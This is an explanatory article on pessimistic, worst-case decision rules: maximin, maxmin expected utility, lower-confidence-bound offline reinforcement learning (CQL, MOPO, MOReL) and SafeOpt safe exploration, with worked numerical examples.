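# Pessimism under uncertainty in AI safety: worst-case decision rules, what they guarantee and what they cost

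## Choosing by the worst plausible case

In decision theory and AI safety, pessimism means ranking options by a low estimate of their value, such as the worst case over a set of plausible models, instead of by the best guess. Researchers have applied it to programs that learn from old records, to the training of language models, and to theoretical agents that nobody could build. Most of these proposals are versions of one short formula.

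A policy is a rule that sets which action an agent takes in each situation, or the probability of each action. Policies are usually compared by expected value, which is the average worth of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A lottery that pays 100 dollars with probability 0.5, 200 with probability 0.2 and 300 with probability 0.3 has an expected value of 180 dollars. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, a policy's value is the expected sum of the rewards it collects, with later rewards counting for less. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives the standard definition. According to expected utility theory, a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected value, with outcomes measured by their utility, or how much the agent cares about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's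 *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls this the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality.

### Risk, uncertainty and two rules

The sum needs probabilities, and often nobody has them. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between "risk", where the distribution of outcomes is known by calculation or from past statistics, and "uncertainty", where it is not, typically because the situation is too unusual to group with others. Knight also thought that the difference does not affect conduct in a single isolated decision, since people turn their opinion into a rough probability and treat it like any other.

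A thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg suggests that it matters whether probabilities are known. In the version in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986), urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and urn B holds 100 balls that are black or red in unknown proportion. A correct bet on the colour of a drawn ball wins 100 dollars. People tend to be indifferent between betting on black and betting on red within either urn, but they prefer any bet on A to any bet on B. No single probability for urn B can explain these preferences, because black and red would each need a probability below one half, and the two must add up to one.

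Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that the person has too little information to settle on one probability, so they consider a set of probabilities and value each bet by its lowest expected utility across the set. If urn B could contain any mixture of red and black balls, a bet on either color is worth 0 in the worst case, because the urn might contain no balls of that color. Each bet on urn A is worth 50.

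This rule has an older and blunter relative. Maximin, in its original form, ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is best. The mathematician Abraham Wald brought it into statistics: MacTutor's *Abraham Wald* traces minimax decision rules, the same idea with losses in place of gains, to a paper of 1939. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, drew on the theory of two-person games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and proved that minimax solutions exist under weak conditions. Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, illustrates the rule with three options and five scenarios:

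| Option | Payoffs in the five scenarios | Worst | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 4, 4, 6, 9 | 4 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 8, 9, 7, 1, 2 | 1 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 8, 8, 3, 7, 5 | 3 | 6.2 |

Maximin picks option 1. Someone who thought the scenarios equally likely would pick option 3.

Maxmin expected utility, the rule for the urns, brings probabilities back but allows several sets of them. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), the standard source, derives the rule from conditions on preferences. Under the most telling condition, uncertainty aversion, a mixture of two equally good bets is at least as good as either. If an agent tosses a fair coin to decide whether to bet on black or red from urn B, its chance of winning is exactly one half whatever the urn contains. The mixture is worth 50 although each bet alone is worth 0, so a worst-case agent can have good reason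 to randomise. An agent that maximises expected value under one set of probabilities never strictly gains by randomising.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions behaves as if judging each option by its lowest expected utility across some set of probability distributions. They also proved that the preferences determine this set, unless the person is indifferent among all options. A machine has no prior preferences from which to derive a set, so its designers have to supply one.

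Written for policies, the common form is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{m \in M}\ V(\pi, m)$$

where $\pi$ is a policy, $M$ is the plausible set (the models, rewards or costs that the agent has not ruled out), and $V(\pi, m)$ is the expected value of the policy if $m$ is the truth. With a single model in $M$ the formula reduces to ordinary expected value. If $M$ contains every possible distribution over the scenarios, it becomes Wald's rule. Everything in between depends on how wide the set is.

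### A familiar action and an untried one

Suppose a warehouse robot has a familiar grip, reliably worth 50 points per crate, and a new grip worth 100 points when it holds and 0 when it slips. The new grip has held in 60% of test trials, so its expected value is 60 points and an expected-value maximiser adopts it.

For maximin the number of trials matters too. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an observed average strays from the true one, gives a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2n}$ after $n$ independent trials, which fails with probability at most $\delta$. With $\delta$ at 5%, and the plausible set containing every success rate within the margin, the choice comes out like this:

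| Trials | Times the grip held | Margin | Lowest plausible value | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 0.304 | 29.6 | familiar |
| 50 | 30 | 0.192 | 40.8 | familiar |
| 100 | 60 | 0.136 | 46.4 | familiar |
| 200 | 120 | 0.096 | 50.4 | new |
| 400 | 240 | 0.068 | 53.2 | new |

Under maximin, the switch to the new grip comes at 185 trials. This caution has some justification, because a grip that held only 40% of the time would still hold at least 12 times in 20 in about 6 test runs out of 100. But a robot that starts with 20 trials and follows maximin never uses the new grip, so it can't find out that the grip is better unless someone else supplies the data.

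Agents that can tolerate mistakes often rank actions by their highest plausible value instead. After 20 trials, that value is about 90 for the new grip, so an optimistic robot tries it, and if the grip is poor, the slips soon lower the estimate. The robot drops some crates but tests its own errors, which a pessimistic robot would not do. According to Jiang and Xie, optimism encourages an agent to leave the region its data covers, while pessimism encourages it to stay inside.

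### Pessimism is not risk aversion

Pessimism about which model is correct is different from risk aversion, though the two are easily confused. Suppose someone can choose between 90 dollars for certain and a bet on a coin known to be fair, which pays 200 dollars on heads and nothing on tails. The plausible set contains only one model, so a pessimist who values every dollar equally takes the bet for its expected 100 dollars. A risk-averse person may well take the 90. Expected utility theory explains that choice by letting each extra dollar add less utility than the last, without any doubt about the probabilities. In Ellsberg's urns the prizes are identical, so risk aversion cannot explain the preference for urn A.

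*Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini, 2006) describes an agent who ranks each option by the minimum of $E_p[u] + c(p)$ over probability models $p$. The utility function $u$ captures the agent's attitude to risk, and the penalty $c(p)$ separately captures the attitude to unknown probabilities. The penalty is larger for far-fetched models, which makes them less able to determine the minimum. If it is zero for models inside a plausible set and infinite for those outside, the formula reduces to Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule.

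Maximin need not come from a gloomy temperament, since it can also follow from a form of risk aversion. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that wants a minimum utility that holds with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and wants that minimum to be as high as possible on average. They prove that such an agent loses nothing by working from a well-designed prediction set, a list of outcomes that contains the true one with the required probability, and choosing the action whose worst result on the list is best. For example, a doctor with a 95% list of two diagnoses would choose the treatment whose worse result across the two is best.

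### Proxy rewards and the search for errors

Much of the interest in pessimism within AI safety comes from a problem with proxy rewards. Designers can rarely write down what they want as a formula, so they have the agent maximise a measurable score that stands in for it. Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, mention the claim that recommender systems built to maximise time on a website may push users towards more extreme views, because that makes the users more predictable. The score would then rise while users got something they would not have asked for.

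A proxy that is accurate on average can still mislead badly once an agent maximises it. Each option's score is its true value plus an error, so the option with the highest score tends to have a large upward error. Suppose every option is truly worth 50, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. The best score will average about 65 among 10 options, 82 among a thousand and 99 among a million, but the winner's true value will still be 50. A stronger optimiser searches more options, so it finds larger errors even if it isn't trying to exploit them.

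Subtracting a margin for error helps, but the margin has to account for every option searched. Suppose the agent also has a fallback worth 60 for certain, which it uses when no option looks good enough in the worst case. A margin that is right 95% of the time for any one option is about 16 points. Subtracting that from the winning score of 82 leaves 66, so the agent wrongly chooses that option over the fallback. A margin that holds for all thousand options at once, again with 95% confidence, is about 39 points. That leaves 43, so the agent uses the fallback.

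Subtracting the same margin from every option's estimate doesn't change their ranking. The ranking can change only if the margins differ, as they do when some actions have far more data than others. Jiang and Xie describe a case where an action with very few samples ranks first by luck, above one with plenty of data and a high reward. To address this, they rank actions by a lower confidence bound, which is the estimate minus a margin chosen so that the true value is very probably above the bound.

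### Penalties as worst cases

Many pessimistic methods subtract a penalty from an estimate instead of explicitly taking a minimum, but the result is the same. If an estimate $\hat v$ is off by at most $b$, the true value lies between $\hat v - b$ and $\hat v + b$, so the lowest plausible value is $\hat v - b$. Maximising the estimate minus the penalty is therefore maximin, with the penalty as the half-width of the plausible set. For example, the fourth column of the warehouse table is 60 minus a hundred times the margin.

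A common penalty measures how far the agent's policy has moved from a base distribution, the ordinary or trusted behaviour from which it may depart only so far. The usual measure is the KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler):

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

Suppose the base $\pi_0$ chooses between two actions with probability 0.5 each and the agent's policy $\pi$ chooses them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2$, about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and infinite if the policy ever takes an action that the base never takes. Swapping the two distributions gives a different number, here 0.51, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

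Using this penalty also amounts to planning for a worst case. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) shows that maximising reward minus such a penalty is equivalent to maximising reward against an imagined opponent who may alter the reward function within limits. With the penalty's weight at 1, the opponent in the example cuts the reward of the favoured action by $\ln 1.8$, or 0.59, and has to raise that of the neglected action by 1.61. Averaged over the agent's own choices, the loss is 0.37, which equals the KL divergence. The opponent must keep the average of $e^{\text{cut}}$ over the base distribution at or below 1, so an action that the base takes half the time can lose at most 0.69, while one that it takes once in a thousand times can lose up to 6.9. Using the penalty therefore amounts to assuming that rewards for rare actions may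 be badly overstated and rewards for common ones only slightly. That assumption may be sensible, but it comes from the shape of the penalty, not from measuring where the reward is wrong.

A penalty does not always equal the worst case. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014), a study of regression problems, lists combinations of loss function and uncertainty set for which the two are equal, and others for which they match only under particular conditions. Where they do not match, the penalty is only an upper bound on the damage, so a method that uses it is more cautious than its uncertainty set requires.

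### What to ask of a pessimistic rule

Two proposals can share the formula and behave quite differently, depending on what their designers put into it. These are the questions to put to each:

- What is uncertain? It may be how the world responds to actions, what the reward should have been, or how much harm a side effect does.
- How do the designers draw the plausible set, and is the truth in it? A worst case over models that are all wrong protects against the wrong things.
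- What is the fallback? Doing nothing, following a known policy and asking a person are all common, and each can be bad in some situations. A car that stops dead on a motorway has not chosen safety.
- What does the rule guarantee, and under which assumptions? A promise to do no worse than the fallback is much weaker than a promise to do nearly as well as the best policy.
- When does the agent freeze, so that caution leaves it doing nothing useful or deferring every time? Kiyani and colleagues note that one can always secure safety by avoiding any action, at the cost of being no practical use.
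- Who can exploit the rule? If one bad model in the plausible set is enough to veto an action, then anyone who can get a model into the set can veto actions. A rival who persuades the robot's designers to keep "the new grip breaks every crate" on the list has ruled out the new grip, however many crates it has lifted.

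## Learning from a fixed dataset without trying things out

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on records of past decisions, without trying anything out. Each record holds a situation, the action taken, the reward that followed and the next situation. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) names medicine and driving as fields that have such records but where letting a program experiment can be costly and risky. Because the agent can't test its estimates, errors in them last at least until someone uses the policy.

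In a fixed dataset, the action with the highest average reward is often one with few records. Suppose each try either succeeds (reward 1) or fails (reward 0), and the dataset contains fifty actions that succeed 30% of the time, each tried twice. There is a 99% chance that at least one of them succeeded both times, and it will outrank an action that succeeds 60% of the time and was tried a thousand times. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) proved in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* that this can happen even when the best action accounts for over 90% of the records. For any dataset size from 500 records up, there is such a problem in which choosing the action with the highest average loses almost 0.3 in reward per decision, on a scale from 0 to 1.

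### The lower confidence bound

Here are two actions with very different amounts of data, and the 95% Hoeffding margin for each:

| Action | Times tried | Average reward | Margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| B | 2 | 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.04 |

An agent that compares averages picks B, while one that compares lower bounds picks A. B would need ten successes in ten tries for its lower bound to exceed A's. If both margins must hold at once with 95% confidence, B's margin grows to 1.05 and its lower bound falls below zero, so its two tries establish nothing about how often it succeeds.

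The guarantee for this rule takes one line. Write $\hat\mu_i$ for the average reward of action $i$, $\mu_i$ for its true value and $b_i$ for its margin. Let $*$ be the best action and $c$ the one with the highest lower bound. If all the margins hold, then

$$\mu_* - \mu_c \;\le\; \mu_* - (\hat\mu_c - b_c) \;\le\; \mu_* - (\hat\mu_* - b_*) \;\le\; 2b_*$$

The first step holds because the true value of $c$ is at least its lower bound, and the second because no action has a higher lower bound than $c$. The third holds because the best action's average is at most one margin below its true value. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) give this derivation in a footnote in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* and regard the result as folklore.

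So the shortfall is at most twice the margin on the best action, however badly the data represent the others. If A is best, the agent loses at most 0.09. If B is best, the bound is 1.92, which is uninformative on a scale from 0 to 1, though the agent could lose as much as 0.44 by choosing A. An agent that picks the highest average has a different bound, $b_* + b_c$, where $b_c$ is the margin on the action that happened to look best, often one tried only twice.

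### Decisions that follow one another

Most tasks take many steps, and an action may be good only because of where it leads. Jin and colleagues extended the rule to this case with pessimistic value iteration, which works backwards from the last step. At each step $h$, for each situation $s$ and action $a$, the algorithm computes

$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = \text{estimated reward} + \text{estimated value of the next situation} - \Gamma_h(s,a)$$

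where $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ is a margin for the error in the two estimates. It raises any negative result to zero and cuts any result that exceeds the most the remaining steps could pay. The policy takes the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$, and that number becomes the value of the situation for the calculation one step earlier. A well-documented action that leads into a poorly documented situation therefore gets a low value too. The margin has the same form as the bonus that exploring agents add to rarely tried actions, with the sign reversed.

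If the margins hold everywhere at once, the shortfall against the best policy $\pi^*$ is at most

$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

This is the one-line guarantee summed over the $H$ steps that the best policy would take. With ten steps, rewards between 0 and 1, and a margin of 0.02 at every step, the agent loses at most 0.4 out of a possible 10. If the dataset has few records for one of those steps and its margin is 1, the bound rises to 2.36.

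The proof assumes that the recorded outcomes actually came from the environment the agent will face. It doesn't assume that the data covers that environment well, so whoever collected the data may have chosen actions in any way, even with hostile intent. If they left out the useful actions, the guarantee would still be true but could be worthless. Faked outcomes could make it false, because a thousand invented successes would give a narrow margin around a false average.

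The other requirement is a valid margin. Jin and colleagues supply one for environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features, and they show that no method could improve the resulting guarantee by more than factors of the number of features and steps. Steier (2025) warns in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that applying such bounds to arbitrary features from a deep network can produce misleading confidence.

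### Why only one good policy needs coverage

Rashidinejad and colleagues measure coverage with a number, $C^*$. For each pair of situation and action, they compare how often it occurs under the best policy with how often it occurs under the process that collected the data. $C^*$ is the largest ratio of the first frequency to the second. It equals 1 if the best policy produced the data, and it is infinite if the best policy relies on a pair the data never contain. In the two-action example, if the counts are typical of the process, $C^*$ is 1.002 when A is best and 501 when B is.

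The number of recorded episodes needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy is of the order of

$$\frac{H^3 S\, C^*}{\varepsilon^2}$$

for a task with $H$ steps and $S$ situations, ignoring logarithms. Wang, Cui and Du (2022), in *On Gap-dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report this rate and a matching lower limit. Halving the tolerated error quadruples the data, and doubling $C^*$ doubles it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same rate, for small enough errors, with a method that never builds a model of the environment.

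The number of available actions does not appear in the formula. As Wang and colleagues point out, the data must cover a good action but need not cover the bad ones. An agent that explores has to try an action to find out that it is bad, whereas a pessimistic agent assumes that actions missing from the data are bad and loses nothing when it is right.

Methods that trust their best estimates need data that covers much more. Any policy might look best by luck, so their guarantees depend on the worst-covered policy they consider. Jiang and Xie give an example in which every sequence of actions leads to a different place. With two actions and 20 steps, there are just over a million sequences, and no dataset can cover all of them with a ratio below a million. But a dataset can cover one sequence well just by recording someone who followed it.

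Pessimism can't compensate for data that cover no good policy. Steier notes that when $C^*$ is infinite, no method can reliably improve on the existing policy without further assumptions, and advises estimating coverage first and not deploying when it is poor. Jiang and Xie show that the agent can still do nearly as well as the best policy that the data do cover. How good that policy is depends entirely on the people or programs that produced the data.

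### Three methods from 2020

Counting how often each action was tried in each situation is impossible when the situations are camera images or joint angles that never repeat exactly. Three methods published in 2020 use neural networks instead of counts, and each builds in pessimism differently.

Conservative Q-learning works on the estimated value $Q$ of each action. Ordinary training moves $Q$ towards a target, the observed reward plus the estimated value of what comes next. The conservative version minimises

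$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(Q - \text{target})^2 + \alpha\,\big(\text{average } Q \text{ of the policy's actions} - \text{average } Q \text{ of the recorded actions}\big)$$

The second term lowers the values of actions that the new policy tends to choose and raises those of actions in the data, with $\alpha$ setting the strength. An action's value therefore falls if the policy chooses it often but it rarely appears in the data. If the policy chooses actions as often as they appear in the data, the two averages cancel. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that the resulting estimates lie below the true value of each successive policy, provided the policy changes slowly. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) described the method as simple to implement and credited it with state-of-the-art results on various datasets.

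The other two methods first learn a simulator from the records and then train the policy inside it. The danger is that the policy will find places where the simulator wrongly predicts high rewards. *MOPO* (2020) lowers the reward wherever the simulator is unsure:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, and $u$ measures uncertainty using several simulators trained on the same data. The resulting policy should do about as well as any policy that stays in situations where $u$ is small.

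*MOReL* (2020) also trains several simulators, but it compares their predictions of the next situation to classify each pair of situation and action as known or unknown. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that a pair is unknown if the largest disagreement between predictions exceeds a threshold. Any policy that reaches an unknown pair moves to a state called HALT, where it collects a low reward and never leaves. According to *Offline Learning for Planning* (2020), the guarantee depends chiefly on the simulator's error on known pairs and how soon the truly best policy would reach HALT.

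The two designs fail in different ways. Under MOPO, a large enough predicted reward can outweigh the penalty. If the simulator predicts 10 points for an action with $u = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, the action still scores 8, even if the prediction is wildly wrong. MOReL would block that action, but it would also block a valuable one whose uncertainty is just past the threshold. MOReL can also fail if the reward for halting is too high relative to other rewards. If ordinary steps earn negative rewards and HALT earns zero, the agent will look for the quickest way into HALT.

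Experimental results were mixed. *MOReL* reported state-of-the-art results on the standard benchmarks of its time. Rashidinejad and colleagues observed that pessimistic simulators had done better on randomly collected data, while methods that keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour had done better on near-expert data. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that MOPO performs well on benchmarks but often fails to reach expert level, even when the dataset contains expert behaviour. In theory, well-calibrated uncertainty estimates and a well-chosen $\lambda$ should prevent that failure.

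Later methods have improved the simulators and largely kept the pessimism. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's penalty with PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, for use on real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a different kind of simulator and ends simulated episodes early where the simulator is unreliable. Its analysis shows that this is equivalent to planning with a MOReL-style halt. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the two 2020 designs as the standard examples. It adds that $u$ should measure uncertainty due to lack of data, not randomness in the environment itself. Penalizing that randomness would make the agent avoid gambles even when their odds are well established, which is risk aversion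 rather than pessimism.

### Whether pessimism is needed

Xiao and colleagues tested the case for pessimism in the simplest setting, a single choice among $k$ actions with a fixed number of records for each. They ranked actions by

$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of tries. A negative $\alpha$ gives the pessimistic rule, zero gives the plain average, and a positive $\alpha$ gives an optimistic rule that favours actions with little data. They proved that all three are minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, meaning that no rule has a much smaller shortfall on its worst problem. This holds for any $\alpha$ up to the size of an ordinary confidence margin.

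The result makes sense because every rule does worst on problems where the least-tried action may be the best, and no way of handling the data can make up for the missing records. For example, if the dataset contains only two tries of B, every rule does poorly in its worst case.

Rashidinejad and colleagues found a large advantage for pessimism because they considered a narrower class of problems, those with small $C^*$, where the best action is well represented in the data. In these problems, choosing by averages can lose almost 0.3 however large the dataset, while the pessimistic rule's loss shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of records. So the case for pessimism depends on believing that whoever produced the data often acted sensibly.

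The rules can perform very differently on individual problems. The pessimistic rule does better when the records cover some good actions and no bad ones, because it picks a good action while the optimistic rule picks an untried bad one. The optimistic rule does better when the records cover only bad actions, but Xiao and colleagues argue that this situation is rarer. When a random half of ten actions has plentiful data, their bound for the pessimistic rule is better than their bound for the optimistic rule in at least 99.6% of cases. With two actions, this is guaranteed in only half of cases. In their simulations, the share of problems on which pessimism was the best of the three rules also grew with the number of actions.

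They also proved that no rule is best on every problem. Any rule that does well on some problems does arbitrarily worse than the best available rule on others. Pessimism does rank first if each rule's shortfall is divided by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value. But this makes large losses count for less when the best action has little data, which is exactly when pessimism does badly. The criterion therefore favors pessimism, and someone who cares about missed opportunities has little reason to accept it.

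### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Pessimism can also matter more than the reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained agents on a standard task in which a simulated robot hops forward and tries not to fall. They replaced the true rewards in the dataset with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by minus one. Many of the resulting policies hopped well, often beating both the behaviour that produced the data and a policy trained to imitate it, and sometimes beating policies trained on the true reward. The full study covered around 16,000 agents, five algorithms and dozens of datasets.

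Part of the explanation is that a pessimistic agent plans ahead to avoid leaving the data, because the low values it gives unfamiliar situations also lower the values of the situations that lead to them. The other part is that the recording of an episode stopped whenever the robot fell, so long episodes in the data are mostly good ones. The agent can therefore stay among recorded situations for long only by staying upright. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct. It is a side effect of the penalty, and the agent has no goal of surviving.

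They show the same mechanism in a small grid world with a key to reach and lava to avoid. Recording stopped early whenever the agent touched lava, while an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. Pessimistic value iteration solved the task under all three wrong rewards, but an agent that imitated the data failed. Imitation copies each recorded action even if the recording ended soon afterwards.

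The effect disappears when the data lack this bias. On a running task where every recorded episode lasted exactly 1,000 steps, agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the recorded behaviour. Datasets that mixed many kinds of behaviour offered many ways to stay within the data, some of them poor, and agents needed the true reward to tell the good ones from the poor ones. More varied data can therefore make an agent more sensitive to a bad reward. Robustness to wrong rewards also depends on the algorithm. The two algorithms with provable pessimism were generally robust, while conservative Q-learning failed almost completely on a walking task.

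These findings weaken the evidence from benchmarks. If an algorithm scores well on the hopping task even when the rewards are zero, its score with the true rewards is weak evidence of how well it uses them. Li and colleagues recommend also training every algorithm on wrong rewards, to check how much its score depends on the true ones.

The result is useful for safety when the data contain only safe situations and some policy can stay within them. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will then very probably stay within them too, whatever its reward. Li and colleagues tried this on a safety benchmark by deleting every record with a safety cost and then running ordinary offline algorithms. The agents performed about as well as the best specialised methods and mostly kept safety costs low, except on one family of tasks where the specialised methods also struggled.

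The same property lets whoever selects the records influence which actions the learner chooses. Deleting the records of an action can rule it out as effectively as penalizing it in the reward, and is harder to notice. Li and colleagues caution that the bias in a dataset may conflict with what the user wants, in which case offline learning would go wrong even with the correct reward.

### When the penalty is too large

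As the penalty grows, the agent eventually copies the data instead of learning from it. Suppose one action has 1,000 tries and an average reward of 0.3, and another has 100 tries and an average of 0.9. With the usual 95% margins, the rule easily prefers the second. If both margins are multiplied by seven, it picks the first, although the data leave almost no doubt that the first is worse. Rashidinejad and colleagues note that as the multiplier grows without limit, the rule picks the most frequent action in the data, so the agent keeps acting but learns nothing from the rewards.

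Copying the most frequent action in the data is sometimes better than using the lower-confidence rule. If the best action makes up more than half of the data, the chance that copying picks a different action falls exponentially with the number of records, much faster than the error bound for the lower-confidence rule. If it makes up less than half, copying can fail completely. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that, for a single repeated choice, no one setting of the penalty achieves the best rate in both cases, so whoever sets it has to judge how close the data are to expert behavior.

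An older form of pessimism, which Matthias Heger proposed in the 1990s, has a different problem. It is a version of Q-learning that values each action by the worst result that can follow it, which is Wald's maximin applied to outcomes. The estimate for an action can only go down, so one bad result affects it permanently, however rare that result is. Chris Gaskett reported in 2003 that such extreme pessimism could do more harm than good.

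In the two-action example, A has failed about 400 times in 1,000 tries, so its worst result is 0. B has succeeded both times, so its worst result is 1. An agent that compares the worst observed results therefore picks B. A confidence margin shrinks as evidence accumulates, but the worst observed result can only stay the same or fall, so this rule favours actions that have been tried too few times to reveal a failure.

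## Exploring only where safety has been established

An offline learner never discovers what its data left out. But engineers can often experiment on a machine that works poorly, as long as no experiment wrecks it. For example, a drone's controller has a few numbers, called gains, that set how strongly the drone corrects errors in its position. Engineers usually tune the gains by trial and error, but some settings make the drone crash. The task is to improve the gains by experiment without ever trying an unsafe setting.

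SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues published in 2015, is the best-known method for this. It uses pessimistic estimates to decide which settings are safe to try, then optimistic estimates to decide which of those are worth trying. This partly solves the problem of the warehouse robot that never learned whether its new grip was better.

### Predicting safety from a few trials

To predict how an untried setting will behave, SafeOpt has to assume that similar settings behave similarly. It expresses this assumption with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves. Before any trials, the distribution covers a wide range of curves but makes very jagged ones improbable. Each measurement then makes curves that pass far from it improbable too, which narrows the range a lot near the measurement and hardly at all far from it. A function called the kernel sets how quickly a measurement's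 influence fades with distance.

For every setting $x$, the Gaussian process gives a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$. SafeOpt's lower confidence bound on safety is $\mu(x) - \beta\,\sigma(x)$, and its upper bound is $\mu(x) + \beta\,\sigma(x)$, where $\beta$ sets how cautious SafeOpt is.

### How SafeOpt picks a trial

The engineers supply at least one setting they know to be safe, and a number $L$, the most that safety can change per unit of distance between settings. If a setting counts as safe when its safety is at least 0, each round goes like this:

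1. SafeOpt certifies every setting $x'$ for which some already certified $x$ has a lower bound of at least $L$ times the distance from $x$ to $x'$.
2. Among the certified settings, it finds the expanders. These are the ones that would certify something new if their safety turned out to equal its upper bound.
3. It also finds the maximisers, whose performance might be the best. Their upper bound on performance is at least as high as the best lower bound of any certified setting.
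4. From the expanders and maximisers, it tries the setting it is most uncertain about, and updates the Gaussian process with the result.

Suppose the setting is a single number, safety changes by at most 1 per unit, and the engineers know that position 0 is safe. A trial there gives a lower bound of 0.3, so safety can't run out before position 0.3, and SafeOpt certifies everything up to that point. A trial at 0.3 gives a lower bound of 0.2, which extends the certified region to 0.5. The estimates might now look like this:

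| Position | Safety | Performance | Expander | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.3 | no | no |
| 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.4 to 0.5 | yes | yes |
| 0.5 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.7 | yes | yes |

Position 0 is not an expander, because even a safety of 0.4 there would certify positions only up to 0.4. It is not a maximiser either, because its performance is at most 0.3, while performance at position 0.3 is at least 0.4. Position 0.5 has the widest range, so SafeOpt tries it next. If the new lower bound on safety there is 0.05, the certified region extends to position 0.55.

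Now suppose that positions between 0.6 and 0.8 are unsafe and the best setting is at 0.9. SafeOpt will never reach 0.9. Safety is zero at 0.6, so it is at most $0.6 - x$ at any earlier position $x$, and a correct lower bound there cannot certify any position past 0.6. More trials only bring the edge of the certified region closer to 0.6.

### What the theorem promises

In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) extended SafeOpt to several safety constraints and proved what it achieves. They define the reachable safe set by starting from the known safe settings, adding any others that someone could certify by knowing the safety of those settings to within $\varepsilon$, and repeating until nothing new qualifies. In the example, this set stops short of the gap.

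Their theorem guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$, both that every setting the algorithm tries is safe and that after a finite number of trials it knows a setting within $\varepsilon$ of the best one in the reachable safe set. The number of trials in this guarantee grows at least in proportion to the size of the reachable set, and halving $\varepsilon$ at least quadruples it. The theorem does not guarantee that the algorithm will get close to the best safe setting overall.

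The theorem needs a safe starting point, well-behaved measurement noise, a finite list of settings and a correct $L$. It also needs an upper limit $B$ on the function's norm, a number that measures how large and how wiggly the function is by the kernel's standards. This limit enters the caution multiplier directly. A common choice after $t-1$ trials is

$$\beta_t = B + R\sqrt{2\,(\gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta))}$$

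where $R$ is the size of the noise and $\gamma_{t-1}$ is the most information that the trials so far could have supplied. The plausible set consists of the functions with norm up to $B$ that fit the measurements. As Berkenkamp and colleagues point out, an adversary could choose the function and the guarantee would still hold, provided the norm stayed within the limit.

As in offline learning, faked measurements can break the guarantee. In the original design the certified set never shrinks, so a dangerous region certified by a few faked readings would stay certified. Faked low readings near the edge of the set could stop the algorithm from expanding it.

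### Tests on a drone

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, ran the first such test on a real robot. A small four-rotor drone had to move one metre sideways in each five-second flight. The algorithm could choose from 10,000 combinations of two controller gains, including some that would certainly cause a crash. It started from a pair that gave poor but stable flight, and a pair counted as safe if it did not perform much worse than that first pair.

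In 30 flights the algorithm never tried an unsafe pair of gains, and it ended with a controller that responded quickly and smoothly. Its first three trials were close together, near the starting pair. It then tried more widely spread pairs to enlarge the safe region, and later concentrated on pairs around the best gains. An ordinary Bayesian optimiser, which uses the same kind of model but doesn't check for safety, would have started with a pair that makes the drone unstable.

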